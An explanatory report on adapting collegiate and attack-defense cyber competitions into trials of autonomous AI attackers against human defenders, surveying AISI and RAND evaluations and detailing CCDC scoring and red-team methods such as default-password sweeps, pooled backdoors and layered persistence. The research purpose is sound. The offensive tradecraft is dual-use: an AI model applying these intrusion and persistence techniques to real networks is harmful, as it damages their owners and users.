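# Collegiate and attack-defense cyber competitions as templates for trials of AI attackers against human defenders

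## What are these competitions, and why use them to test AI attackers?

In cyber competitions, teams attack or defend computer systems that the organizers built for the event. Universities use them to teach and assess students, and the wider hacking community uses them to determine who is best. In a Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), students keep a business network running while professional attackers break into it. In an attack-defense final, expert teams break into each other's systems while repairing their own. AI systems have entered both kinds of event, mostly as defenders in the collegiate ones.

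AI agents can now plan and carry out an intrusion with little or no human help, but the organizations that test these agents rarely include human defenders. Competitions already have human defenders, so parts of their formats might be useful for a trial, meaning a test in which an AI attacker tries to break into a network while people defend it.

### A small network and some vocabulary

A company's network might include a web shop, a mail server, a database of customer orders and a few office computers. The people or agents who defend this network are the blue team, and those who play the attacker are the red team. An AI attacker is a red team of one or more AI agents working largely on their own.

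Suppose the red team gets into the web shop through an old flaw and then reaches the database. The blue team may notice an odd login, or it may notice nothing until a customer complains. It can then lock the account, repair the flaw or disconnect the shop, which would end the attack but also halt sales.

Organizers count break-ins by hiding a flag in the database. A flag is a secret string that someone can learn only by reaching the place where it is stored. Contests built on this idea are called capture the flag, or CTF. A jeopardy-style CTF would turn the example network into separate puzzles, with the shop's flaw as one and the database as another, each worth points. There would be no defenders, and players would not need to find a way from the shop to the database. In an attack-defense CTF, every team receives its own copy of the shop and the mail server, including their flaws. Each team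 steals flags from the other teams' copies and patches its own without breaking the shop.

### The two families

The Center for Infrastructure Assurance and Security (CIAS) at the University of Texas at San Antonio hosted the first CCDC in April 2005, for colleges in the Southwestern region. According to CIAS, participation grew from 5 schools and 40 students that year to 241 schools and 2,880 students in 2019. The competition's stated purpose is to give colleges that teach computer security a controlled setting in which to assess how well their students can protect a company's network. A team of up to eight students takes over an existing "commercial" network, much as a new employee would, whereas other exercises had students design a network and secure it over a whole semester. The team's score depends on keeping services available and answering business requests as well as on handling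 attacks.

The best-known attack-defense final belongs to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas that has run a CTF since 1996. A player's account in SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025) describes a jeopardy-style qualifying round that sends twelve teams to a final played mainly as attack-defense over two and a half days. Some teams bring 30 or more people. Points come from stolen flags, from successful defense and from services that still work. Nobody there is a designated attacker or a designated defender, since every team is both. (An AI agent helped one team win a side event that year, but that event consisted of one-on-one puzzle races.)

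The two families of competition combine attack and defense differently. In CCDC, the attackers and defenders are separate teams, and the defenders also have a business to run. In the DEF CON final, each team both attacks and defends, and the players are some of the strongest hackers in the world.

### What most tests of AI hacking leave out

The most direct case for adding defenders comes from RAND, an American research organization, and from how quickly one of its own tests went out of date. RAND ran that test, a randomized study, between September 2025 and January 2026 at the request of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with AI chatbots and half without. The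 AI made little measurable difference. Novices did somewhat better with it on the easiest chain of attacks, but almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the operator did little except deal with hung processes.

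Sperisen and colleagues conclude that CTF challenges may be close to the point where every capable model passes them, so that they can no longer distinguish between those models. They recommend that evaluations of offensive ability include active defenders who can detect and counter attacks, partly because the same models may also be strengthening defenders, an effect that a test with only an attacker cannot measure. They acknowledge that tests with live defenders are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

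They also observed that one model used progress that another model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. If organizers ran two AI attackers on the example network without restoring it in between, they would credit the later one with the earlier one's work.

### Evaluators' practice in late 2026

AISI knew about the missing defenders by early 2025, when a talk by Ghanem (2025), *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, listed the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of CTF tests. AISI responded by building cyber ranges, whole simulated networks that a model has to work its way through. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 an Anthropic model became the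 first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

That range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. A month later, a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's other range in 3 of 10. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI described both ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks" and promised to include active defenses in future ones.

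AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, 2026, reports the newest result, from a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With both models' cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 that ran to completion. Protective software ran on the machines, but according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the range had no security operations center (the team that watches a company's alerts around the clock), and neither people nor AI responded to incidents.

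The timings show how much that omission could matter. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by the account in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Those are long stretches in which an alert watcher might have seen something and acted, or might have seen nothing at all. The test cannot separate these possibilities. (The figures also bear on scheduling, since a day at the national CCDC final has eight or more hours of play. A CCDC network would probably fall faster than a hardened one, but nobody should assume that a whole intrusion fits into an afternoon.)

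Other evaluators test parts of what is missing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the security company includes evasion among its short, self-contained tasks. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a benchmark, tests models against protective software on the target machines. It concluded that AI systems were not yet reliable autonomous attackers, but Zero Energy has made that conclusion out of date, at least for networks where nobody responds. Passing such tests shows that a model can get past a given product or detection rule. It does not show whether a person would have become suspicious over several hours, because people combine weak signs, ask colleagues and sometimes disconnect systems on a hunch.

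A few experiments do have a live defense. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) makes the right comparison, measuring an AI attacker's success with and without defenders on the same infrastructure, but its defenders are AI agents. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of attack-defense CTFs, also uses AI agents on both sides. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) had five people with experience in reading logs face an automated attacker, but they served as a baseline for the software defenders under test.

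The closest thing to a trial may be a Russian exercise. *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026) describes how corporate security teams spent eight hours one day in October investigating attacks by people and by AI agents. The teams had to reconstruct each attack from entry point to goal and determine whether a human or an agent was behind it. Here too the organizers, the security company Positive Technologies, scored the defenders. The published results rank the teams but don't show how the AI attackers did against them compared with the human attackers.

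Testing an AI attacker against human defenders shows how it would fare against a security team made up of people, which is what a hospital or a bank with such a team would want to know. AI defenders are cheap, tireless and easy to reset, and they may well be enough for tracking progress from one model to the next. But when both sides are AI, it is hard to tell whether an attack failed because the attacker is weak or because the defending model is strong. People vary even more than AI defenders, but professional security staff have a long record against human attackers with which to compare the results.

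### What a trial should measure

A trial should establish whether the attacker got in, how far it went, how soon the blue team noticed it, whether the blue team removed it, and what the defense cost the business. Existing tests cover the first items on this list fairly well but barely cover the last ones.

What counts as getting in depends on where the attacker starts. Because of a configuration mistake, the models in Zero Energy could reach more of the internal network at the start than AISI had intended. AISI therefore treats the runs as starting from something close to an existing foothold, and Thesis9 reports that the next version will test outside and inside starts separately. For now, Zero Energy is better evidence of how far the models can go than of how they would break in from outside.

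Measuring how far an attacker gets requires a scale. The Last Ones provides one with its 32 steps. The first model to finish the range completed 22 steps on average, which is more informative than reporting that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The example network would have a shorter scale, perhaps the shop, an office computer, the order database, and finally control of every account. With defenders present, distance also depends on how well they respond. If the blue team stops one attacker at the shop and another reaches the database, the first scores lower, even if both would have gained control of every account on an undefended network.

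Measuring how long defenders take to notice an attack requires a range with defenders on it. Evaluators have to record when the attacker acted and when a defender recognized it. They also have to check that each alarm refers to the real attack, because a blue team that raises one every ten minutes will eventually be right by chance. It is harder to establish that the defenders have removed the attacker. The blue team may lock the account it found but miss a backdoor the attacker left on the mail server, so someone has to know everything the attacker planted before declaring it gone.

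Cost belongs on the list because otherwise a blue team could win by switching off the web shop, which would stop the attackers but bankrupt the company. Antipov writes that judges in the October exercise weighed possible damage to the business along with the technical quality of the investigation, and that the winning team preserved the most profit for its fictional company. CCDC also discourages such shutdowns by scoring working services and finished business tasks.

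### Ranking people, measuring an attacker

The central difficulty is that organizers built these competitions to rank and teach people, whereas a trial has to measure one attacker. A ranking needs only the differences between teams. If the red team at a CCDC is unusually strong, every student team loses points, but the order at the top stays much the same, so the ranking still works. A score that cancels out the attacker's strength in this way is useless for a trial.

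A different version of this problem arises in attack-defense finals, where the number of flags a team captures depends on both its skill at attack and how slowly its opponents patch. If an AI attacker scored highly in such a final, it could be because the AI was strong or because its rivals were distracted, since each was also attacking eleven other teams.

Students enter a CCDC to learn, so a break-in at a network that eight of them took over that morning may be due more to their inexperience than to the attacker's skill. RAND's warning about the skill of the defenders applies strongly here, but professional organizations vary too. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, August 2026) describes two simulated attacks by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that ended very differently. An AI attacker's result against one blue team therefore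 means little until a human red team has attacked the same network under the same conditions, with a blue team of similar skill.

A single trial also means little. AISI could run GPT-6.2 Astra twelve times because its range had no human defenders, who would tire and remember earlier runs. CCDC helps with this because every student team defends its own copy of the same network. A single weekend therefore already contains several attacks on identical networks, each against people who have not seen it before.

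## How does a Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition work?

A CCDC season runs from qualifiers through nine regional competitions to a national final. The regions share national rules, but each builds its own network and sets its own scoring weights. This section follows a team from the Northeast because that region gave its teams unusually detailed instructions in 2026. It also draws on students' accounts of events elsewhere.

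The Northeast season opened on January 31 with a four-and-a-half-hour qualifier that students played from their own campuses. In March, the qualifying teams met at a community college in Massachusetts and played for six hours on Friday and five on Saturday. According to NECCDL's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026), the handbook from the volunteer league that runs the region, the winner goes to the national final and the runner-up gets another chance in a wildcard round. The national final in April lasted 16 hours over two days.

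### Taking over the network

In the 2026 storyline, ChefOps, a company that runs computer systems for restaurants, has just hired the students. One of its clients is a regional chain with old equipment that it is trying to modernize. This kind of event is usually called "inherit and defend", according to National CyberWatch Center's *Preparing for the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC)*, a guide for new teams from about 2013.

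The organizers deliberately give teams a network in bad shape. For the 2017 Northeast regional, they invented a fantasy baseball start-up. NECCDC's *Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Team Packet* (2017) includes a letter in which the founder admits to the new staff that nobody at the company is really an administrator. The packet lists 25 systems, all of which shared one default password. The organizers also warned that some of the documentation was probably out of date.

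Other networks are larger, such as the one at the 2025 Western regional, where a student counted about 39 machines (moonpiedumplings, *WRCCDC Regionals Writeup*, 2025). The team began with only three workstations that worked and had internet access. One machine it inherited contained malware and a web page that let any visitor run programs with full control of the machine. The organizers scored that page as a service, so the team would have lost points for removing it. A member of the competition staff, playing an employee, came to the room to practice programming on it.

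Teams know more about the network beforehand in some competitions than in others. A week before the Northeast qualifier, teams could join an optional two-hour rehearsal on part of the network, and NECCDL's *2026 Season Qualifier Blue Team Packet* (2026) names much of the software in advance. Students could therefore practice with the same products, but they still had to find out how the organizers had misconfigured them.

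### The first minutes

At the qualifier, the organizers released the login details and started scoring at the same moment, 10:00 a.m., so teams had no time to look around before scoring began. In UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026), the captain of a Texas team that reached the 2026 national final says the team prepared for this by giving each member a list of actions to carry out as soon as they touched the keyboard and rehearsing them many times.

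Such a list usually starts with changing the default passwords and tightening the firewall, which controls what traffic enters and leaves the network. Students then delete unneeded accounts, switch off unnecessary services and install updates. The National CyberWatch Center guide draws this advice from former competitors and red team members, who found that new teams often neglected these basics.

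Every item on the list can also break something. A coach quoted in the guide saw a team write firewall rules so strict that they blocked the organizers' scoring system from reaching the team's services. Changing passwords can cause a similar problem, because some automated tests log in as an ordinary user. Under National CyberWatch Center's *2025 Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Qualifier Team Packet* (2025), students may change administrators' passwords freely, because the scoring system never uses those accounts, but they have to report other changes in the way the judges prescribe. Some regions have required a written request for a password change or have limited changes to one an hour.

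### Keeping services up

The organizers measure uptime with a scoring engine, a program that repeatedly uses each team's services the way a customer or employee would. An open-source version works in rounds, according to ScoringEngine's *Overview*. A central process sends out one batch of service checks, worker processes run them against the teams' networks, and the central process stores the results and waits for the next round.

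A service must work correctly to pass. In the Mid-Atlantic event, the scoring engine tests a website by requesting a particular page and comparing the result with a stored copy. It tests email by sending and receiving a message through a real account. It also sends a lookup request to the team's name server, which translates names such as a shop's web address into numerical addresses. A web server that returns the attackers' page instead of the shop's therefore fails, just as it would if it were switched off.

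In the Northeast, each passed check adds points, with more for important services, and a failed check adds nothing. With no other rule, a team whose service is down for an hour misses only the points it would have earned from that service in that hour. Many events therefore also deduct points for long outages. This deduction is called an SLA penalty, after the service-level agreements in which companies promise customers a certain availability. At the 2012 national final, a team lost 50 points for every six failed checks in a row.

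ScoringEngine's *SLA Penalties & Dynamic Scoring* describes an optional penalty that grows with the length of an outage. Under the standard settings, after five failed checks in a row a team loses 10% of the points the service has earned. The deduction is 20% after six, and so on up to 50%. With checks every five minutes, the penalty begins 20 to 25 minutes into an outage, so students have time to restart a server without incurring it. It reaches its maximum about 20 minutes later.

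A scoring engine checks only what its designers thought of, so it could miss a team that keeps the shop's public page running but locks out every employee who has to fill orders. The Northeast organizers therefore occasionally pick an employee and a system at random and test whether that person can connect. Each failure takes five points from the team's budget for technical help. The team can recover those points if it explains the cause in a report, the red team confirms the activity, and the judges accept the lockout as a proper response.

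Anyone who changes a system so that the scoring engine records a broken service as working risks disqualification, even if the change was unintentional. This rule appears in NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rules for the 2026 season.

### Answering injects

Meanwhile, the team keeps receiving business tasks, called injects, usually as messages from a supervisor or repair tickets. Past injects have included resetting a password, writing a social media policy, and moving an online shop to another server without interrupting sales. Another was to open a file-transfer service for two hours and then close it.

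At the Northeast regional, students don't know how many points an inject is worth, and they get nothing for a late answer. The judges score some injects on fixed criteria and others by ranking the teams' answers, so a team's score on the ranked injects depends on how well the other teams write. At the Western regional, the judges scheduled injects so that at least two were nearly always open. By the last morning they had scored 3,500 items, spending about 45 seconds on each.

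Some injects matter later in the competition. The Western organizers asked for a disaster recovery plan, and a couple of hours later staff in costume walked into the rooms and took machines that ran several of each team's services. Only four teams recovered. The moonpiedumplings team had written a plan for moving those services elsewhere but had never carried it out. According to the organizers' debriefing, the red team used the distraction to break into other machines.

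Teams sometimes do better to refuse a request. The mock chief executive may ask for a change that would weaken security, and the captain has to explain, without jargon, why the change would be expensive for the business. NECCDL's *Info Session #2* (2026), from the Northeast organizers, warns students not to share everything people ask for.

### Reporting attacks and recovering from them

Under the national rules, a team that notices an intrusion may win back some of the points it lost by writing a thorough and correct incident report. The report must give the IP addresses involved, a timeline, the access the attackers gained, the damage they did and how the team will repair the flaw. A vague report earns no partial credit.

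The Northeast organizers go further and may add to the red team's points when a report is very poor. NECCDL therefore advises students to submit only reports they have confidence in. The penalty discourages teams from reporting every strange event in the hope that some were attacks. In the Mid-Atlantic, a good report earns points of its own, and judges may subtract points for frivolous ones.

Students often can't tell an attack from their own mistake. If customers can't reach the shop, the red team may have taken it down, or a teammate may have made the firewall too strict. Even the organizers may be unsure. At the Western regional, the technical staff used a sheet of the red team's plans to guess whether the red team had caused a problem. They also returned many points to teams after the event, because some of the faults turned out to be the organizers' own.

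After working out what happened, the team has to restore the system. At the 2026 national final, the team from UT San Antonio lost its main identity systems, the servers that control who can log in. It rebuilt them from scratch while business requests kept arriving, and finished sixth.

A team that can't repair a server can spend points to have the organizers reset it. Northeast teams have 1,000 points to spend on help, and a reset has a base charge of 30. Since 2026, the base charge for each request that uses points has been multiplied by the next number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13). The first two resets take 30 points each, the third 60 and the seventh 390. Seven resets would use 990 of the 1,000 points if the team spent points on nothing else. The charge reduces the service score but not the inject score.

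Buying a reset doesn't restore the points missed while the service was down. The reset also returns the server to its pre-competition state, presumably with its original flaws, so the team has to secure it again before the attackers return. Restoring the team's own backup can be worse, because in past events red teams broke in so early that the backups already contained their persistence, the hidden access that lets an attacker come back.

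### Who runs the event

Four groups besides the red team help run the event. The black team, which the national rules also call operations, builds and runs the competition. In the Northeast, it handles the teams' networks, the remote access and the scoring engine, and it sells the resets. Its members need access to the students' machines for scoring and repairs, and the students must grant it when asked.

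White team members are the judges, who watch the students, enforce the rules and evaluate performance. At the Northeast regional competition, moderators in each room relay questions, and senior judges issue and mark the injects. The chief judge there must not have any past or present connection to a school in the league.

The orange team plays the company's customers and employees. At the Western regional, its members called the students to report broken services and recorded who called back. Answering the phone counted for 40% of that part of the score, and working services and customer service counted for 30% each. The students' most common mistakes were not answering, hanging up and forgetting to return the call.

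Gold team volunteers handle support and communication. In the Northeast, they include the competition director and the people who look after logistics and sponsors.

The roles assigned to these team colors vary between events. In the Mid-Atlantic packet, the black team consists mainly of judges at the students' own campuses, and a green team provides technical support. At the Western regional, the same people served as both the black and orange teams. Comparing staff numbers across events therefore requires checking what each team did.

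The professionals on the red team attack every school's network (the next section describes them and their methods). Coaches may not join the red team or any staff team, which removes one conflict of interest.

### What the students may and may not do

Each school registers up to twelve students and picks eight to compete. The national rules allow substitutions during an event only in extreme circumstances and with the director's approval, but in the Northeast a team may field a different eight on another day.

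Those eight may not get outside help, including from coaches, friends or sponsors, at any time during the event, even overnight. They may bring printed books and checklists, but they need permission to bring laptops, phones or memory sticks. They may use the internet where the event provides it, but only for resources that are free and open to every team, such as public support forums. This rules out a manufacturer's help pages for paying customers.

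A team that wants to use software its students wrote must publish each tool on a public site at least three months before using it. The team must also declare the tool to the organizers, stop changing it by a set date, and let the organizers share it with the other teams at the event. In the Northeast, the deadline for changes was January 19, twelve days before the qualifier. The rules seem intended to prevent a school from winning with a secret program and to let organizers inspect what will run on their network.

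Student-written tools also may not use anything outside the competition network, except for simple name lookups. NCCDC explicitly bans cloud services and cloud processing, so a program that sent a server's logs to an AI model in the cloud would break the rules unless the organizers made an exception. Tools must not deliberately break a system's normal functions, which rules out a script that cuts every outgoing connection after 30 seconds.

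Students may examine and defend their own systems and break off suspicious connections. A team that attacks anything outside its own network faces immediate disqualification.

Teams are responsible for any defense that interferes with the scoring engine, even if they blocked the engine by accident or mistook its visits for an attack. They therefore have to separate legitimate traffic from hostile traffic, as a security team at a real business does, because blocking every unfamiliar visitor would also block customers.

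The organizers don't publish running scores, though they may show the ranking at the start of each day. Teams can often see which of their services are passing checks, but they can't see how many points they have lost to the red team, so they can't discover a missed intrusion by watching their score fall.

### Turning the event into a score

The Northeast regional scores services from 0 to 50 and injects from 0 to 50, and subtracts up to 50 for successful attacks. A team that kept every service up, completed every inject perfectly and kept the attackers out would get 100. Once a team has lost 50 points to the red team, further break-ins don't increase the deduction.

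Other events divide the points differently. In the Mid-Atlantic, judges choose the percentages within published ranges. NECCDC (2015), an older set of Northeast rules, gave attacks and incident reports a share of the total, whereas the 2026 rules subtract points.

| Event | Services | Injects | Attacks and incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, 2026 | 50% | 50% | up to 50% subtracted |
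| Mid-Atlantic qualifier, 2025 | 35–50% | 35–50% | 10–20% |
| Northeast, 2015 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

To illustrate the 2026 formula, suppose each team runs twenty services and the scoring engine checks each one every five minutes for eight hours. That makes 96 checks per service, or 1,920 in all. If every check counts equally, each is worth about 0.026 points. A team with one service down for an hour fails 12 checks and loses roughly 0.3 points, so no single failure decides the result.

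Team A passes 1,536 of its checks, or 80%, and earns 40 points for services. It earns 30 for injects and loses 22 to the red team. Team B passes only 1,152 checks, or 60%, and earns 30 points. The difference is as large as if Team B had left four more services down all day. But Team B is much better at the business tasks and earns 45 for them, while losing 27 to the red team. Both teams finish with 48:

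- Team A: 40 + 30 − 22 = 48
- Team B: 30 + 45 − 27 = 48

Calling this a tie makes sense if the organizers want to know who did the whole job best. It says little about how either team handled the attackers. Team A may have lost 22 points because it suffered few break-ins, or because it suffered many and reported them well. (A later section takes up which of these points could measure an AI attacker.)

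The tie also depends on the weights. Under the 2015 weights, Team A's service and inject results would be worth 32 and 24 points, and Team B's 24 and 36. Suppose each team also kept the same share of the remaining 20 points as the red team failed to take under the 2026 formula, about 11 points for Team A and 9 for Team B. Team B would then win 69 to 67.

### Why a team can't win by unplugging everything

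Points for services and injects make a complete shutdown a losing strategy. Under the 2026 formula, a team that disconnected its network at the start would earn nothing for services and lose nothing to the attackers. It might still earn, say, 15 points for a few policy memos, which would be its final score. Teams A and B would finish far ahead despite losing dozens of points between them.

The formula alone doesn't remove the temptation to unplug part of the network. In the example, one service is worth 2.5 points over the whole day, so switching it off with four hours left loses 1.25 points. If students expect to lose 3 points from a break-in through that service, they gain by switching it off. The growing penalty described above would take at most half of the 1.25 points that the service had already earned, raising the total loss to just under 1.9 points, which is still less than 3.

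Organizers therefore also forbid disconnecting a service, and the Northeast region may penalize it according to the service's importance. In 2015, the region's penalty for physically disconnecting or powering off network equipment was roughly equal to four hours of downtime. If the penalty applied to every service in the example, a team would lose 25 points, more than the red team took from Team A.

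Injects prevent students from protecting the network by keeping the web pages and mail running and forbidding every change. The business keeps asking for new accounts and new software, so students have to keep altering systems they have just secured. When an inject requires a file-transfer service, they have to open a new way into the network while the red team is looking for one, and keep it open until the two hours are up.

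## Who plays the attacker in collegiate competitions, and how?

The attackers are volunteers. NCCDC's national rules define the red team as "penetration testing professionals", people whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The description fits the core of the national red team. Evan Anderson, who runs a security company in Denver, writes in Security Intelligence that he and David Cowen, a consultant, founded the team in the competition's second year. Both were still on it in April 2026, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from the attackers' hotel suite in Las Vegas.

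Regional red teams are more mixed. Kopchak (2020) writes in *NECCDC 2020* that many of the Northeast attackers, himself included, don't do offensive work full time and rely on what they know from running the same products. That year he was responsible for attacking the students' firewalls. He had hardly used that brand, so he prepared by reading the manufacturer's public documentation. A Pacific Rim volunteer interviewed for *Behind the scenes at a regional NCCD competition* had spent most of his career on defense and joined to learn how attackers think. Even the national team takes newcomers. Qweary (2026) describes in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* getting five days' notice for the 2026 final while working as a locksmith and in a first year of red teaming.

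Most people seem to become attackers through someone they know or through an employer. According to the NCCDC volunteer page, some positions are open to the public while others come with sponsorship, and technical roles may require an interview and a résumé. Former competitors also return as attackers. Magill, a former captain of the University of Central Florida team, mentions in his 2026 essay *CCDC* that some graduates of his program now play on red teams.

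### Tools and head starts

Attackers write new malware for the competition because students may install antivirus software, which recognizes the common kinds. The developer of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security testers use to imitate attackers, played on the national red team for several years. In Cobalt Strike's *National CCDC Red Team Fair and Balanced* (2013), he describes writing a small program for that season that no antivirus product he had to worry about would catch. Alex Levinson, one of the red team's leaders in 2026, told the Times that the students' opponents are still expected to bring something "they have never seen before".

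Over the years the members have pooled these private tools. *The Importance of CCDC Red Team Tooling* (2017) describes how members connected their projects so that one person's method of keeping access would work inside another person's program. According to *Red Teaming at NCCDC 2018* (2018), one member packed more than a dozen colleagues' hidden-access programs into a single file for each operating system, and every attacker at the final installed it. The package gave each student network the same set of backdoors and kept different attackers' programs from conflicting. Using automated scanning and scripted attacks as well, the red team got into many machines on every team's network in well under five minutes.

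That speed comes partly from what the organizers give the red team. In the Northeast, the red team receives the same packet as the students, so NECCDL's *Red Team Advice* tells students to treat every starting password as stolen. Hurricane Labs' *NECCDC 2019* (2019) adds that the attackers that year also had their own machine inside each network, behind the firewall. Magill explains that the Southeast region lets its red team plant access before the students start. The Western regional, by contrast, once gave students two hours to secure their systems before the attacks began (Cobalt Strike's *WRCCDC A Red Team Member's Perspective*).

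Students don't always know which of these conditions applies. Magill complains that the red team at the 2026 national final used access it had been given to the hypervisor, the software that runs a team's virtual machines. He says every team had assumed that nationals had no planted access. His team permanently lost control of its systems with hours left to play.

### An attack over two days

At the national final, attackers and students start at the same moment. Cobalt Strike (2015) warned that year's finalists that their network would stay uncompromised for about five seconds. A script tries default passwords and old, well-known flaws on every team at once. In 2013 the developer did this by hand in one or two minutes. In 2026 Qweary's crew took control of its opponents' central account system within 15 minutes.

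None of this takes rare skill. The attackers at a student competition at Iowa State University reported in International CDC's *Red Team Debrief* (2026) that default passwords were the most common way in. About a quarter of the teams had also left one default setting unchanged, which let an attacker become the administrator of a management system. But attackers do need to move fast at the start, because the easy ways in soon close. In the Cobalt Strike developer's experience, an attacker who isn't already inside by the time students have patched their machines and set up a firewall probably won't get in.

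Attackers then install several kinds of persistence mechanisms to keep their access, and leave some unused because students can't notice a backdoor that does nothing. *Red Teaming for Pacific Rim CCDC 2017* (Dimmock, 2017) describes a central group that managed more than 100 compromised sessions at a time and reserved one server only for regaining lost access. Qweary's records from the 2026 final list 44 persistence mechanisms on 13 machines. Students who remove the attacker's most noticeable program often see the attacker return five minutes later and wrongly conclude that someone has broken in again.

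For the rest of the first day, the national red team traditionally has orders to stay silent. Its members record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files while the students finish their injects and save snapshots (stored copies of a machine's state) they believe are clean. On the second day the attackers destroy what they can reach, and they do it again whenever the students restore a snapshot that contains a backdoor. In 2013 this went on all morning, until many teams gave up the previous day's work and went back to the original image.

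The 2026 final ended similarly. The red team had hidden one piece of malware in every network, and when it activated, the scoreboard turned almost entirely red. Only Qweary's opponents stayed up, because they had found the malware beforehand.

Not every event follows this plan. ap3x writes in *Conquering Goliath as a CCDC Blue Teamer* that red teams at qualifiers mostly test their tools and run light attacks. Many attackers also reveal themselves on purpose. In the Northeast, they put dancing bananas and giant mouse pointers on students' screens, partly to add stress and partly to show students that their machines are compromised. Magill remembers the attackers his team faced at the 2024 final as clever and quiet. He writes that in 2026 the attackers overwhelmed his team by using AI tools against all of its web applications at once.

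In a trial, these habits spoil one of the most useful measurements, how long the blue team takes to detect the red team. If a blue team first notices the red team at 10 a.m. on the second day, that may be because the red team captain told the attackers to start breaking things then.

### How a break-in becomes points

A break-in changes the score only if someone records it. At the 2013 final, administrator-level access counted once for each distinct method, so attackers had no reason to repeat a method on the same team. Stolen credit card numbers and other marked data earned separate points. In 2018 the organizers began requiring attackers to prove their access by placing a flag on the victim's machine, where a monitoring program confirmed that the access was real and had lasted. The red team kept its own reports on a shared platform, which also showed in real time which backdoors still responded.

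Scoring at other events depends more on what attackers write down, as at the 2026 Western regional, where the red team filed scoring tickets. Qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, reports filing more than 30 on the first day with an AI tool keeping the records, compared with 5 to 10 over a whole event before. The volunteer in charge of scoring then told the red team to submit only new, creative or especially damaging findings after day one. A count of tickets from that weekend would therefore reflect how fast the attackers could write on the first day and which findings the organizers would accept after that.

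Attackers can also misread why an attack failed. At Iowa State, they missed flags because some machines couldn't reach the server that approves logins, or had the necessary connections closed. A student may have closed those connections as a deliberate defense or broken them by accident. The attackers can't tell which, so someone has to check from inside the network before crediting the defense.

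### Roaming attackers and assigned crews

Red teams divide the work in two main ways. At the 2026 Western regional, about 30 attackers took part over the two days, and all of them could attack any of the nine blue teams. The national final a month later also had about 30 attackers, but a separate crew of two to four people, under one lead, attacked each blue team. Crews rarely attacked another crew's target, because doing so might expose a colleague's backdoors.

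| Event | Attackers | Blue teams | Attackers per blue team | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National final, 2013 | 20 | 10 | 2 | two assigned to each team |
| Western invitational, 2025–26 season | 8–12 | 45 | about 0.2 | shared among all teams |
| Western regional, 2026 | about 30 | 9 | about 3.3 | roaming |
| National final, 2026 | about 30 | 11 | about 2.7 | crews of two to four |

The two big 2026 events had similar numbers of attackers per team, so the difference between them is who attacked whom. The invitational had only one attacker for every four to six networks, so a team may have had a quiet afternoon only because no attacker had time for its network. Qweary admits being unable to keep track of that many machines.

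How attackers are organized depends on more than whether an event is regional or national. The Pacific Rim volunteer was one of 30 attackers and belonged to a crew of four assigned to one blue team. Cobalt Strike's *CCDC Red Teams Ten Tips to Maximize Success* recommends such crews if students should learn to hunt a well-hidden intruder. It recommends dividing attackers by specialty (websites, Windows, wireless) if students should face many kinds of attack.

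The Times describes seven veterans in the Las Vegas suite, while Qweary's figure for the red team is 30. The seven were probably just the people in the room, since seven attackers could not have supplied 11 teams with two each. The network was in San Antonio, and Qweary attacked it remotely and talked to teammates over chat. One of those teammates went out to walk his dog during play.

### How even is the pressure?

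When the Cobalt Strike developer described assigning a crew of attackers to each team, his girlfriend immediately objected that some team would get the less skilled attackers. He answered that the rest of the setup evens things out. The opening attack is the same for every team, and he checked that all teams were compromised in the same way before doing anything else. By 2015, each crew's lead had to have proved themselves at an earlier final. A crew that loses its access can ask the people who manage the shared backdoors to let it back in, and when one crew finds a new weakness, the others try it on their own targets.

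These measures do a lot for the first few minutes and less for the two days that follow. Crews choose their own tools and targets after the opening, and a crew of four can do more than a crew of two. The attackers also react to particular teams. Magill's team brought a detection program its students had written, and the red team prepared ways to break it and looked for it on the network to work out which team was his. (The attackers told him they would have gone after that sort of tool whoever had brought it.)

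Some unevenness is deliberate. At the Western regional, the red team's lead raised or lowered the pressure on individual teams, and the 2018 platform had charts showing which teams "could use some extra attention". This may be good teaching, but it ruins a comparison. If attackers ease off a struggling team and press a strong one, the two can end with similar losses despite very different defenses.

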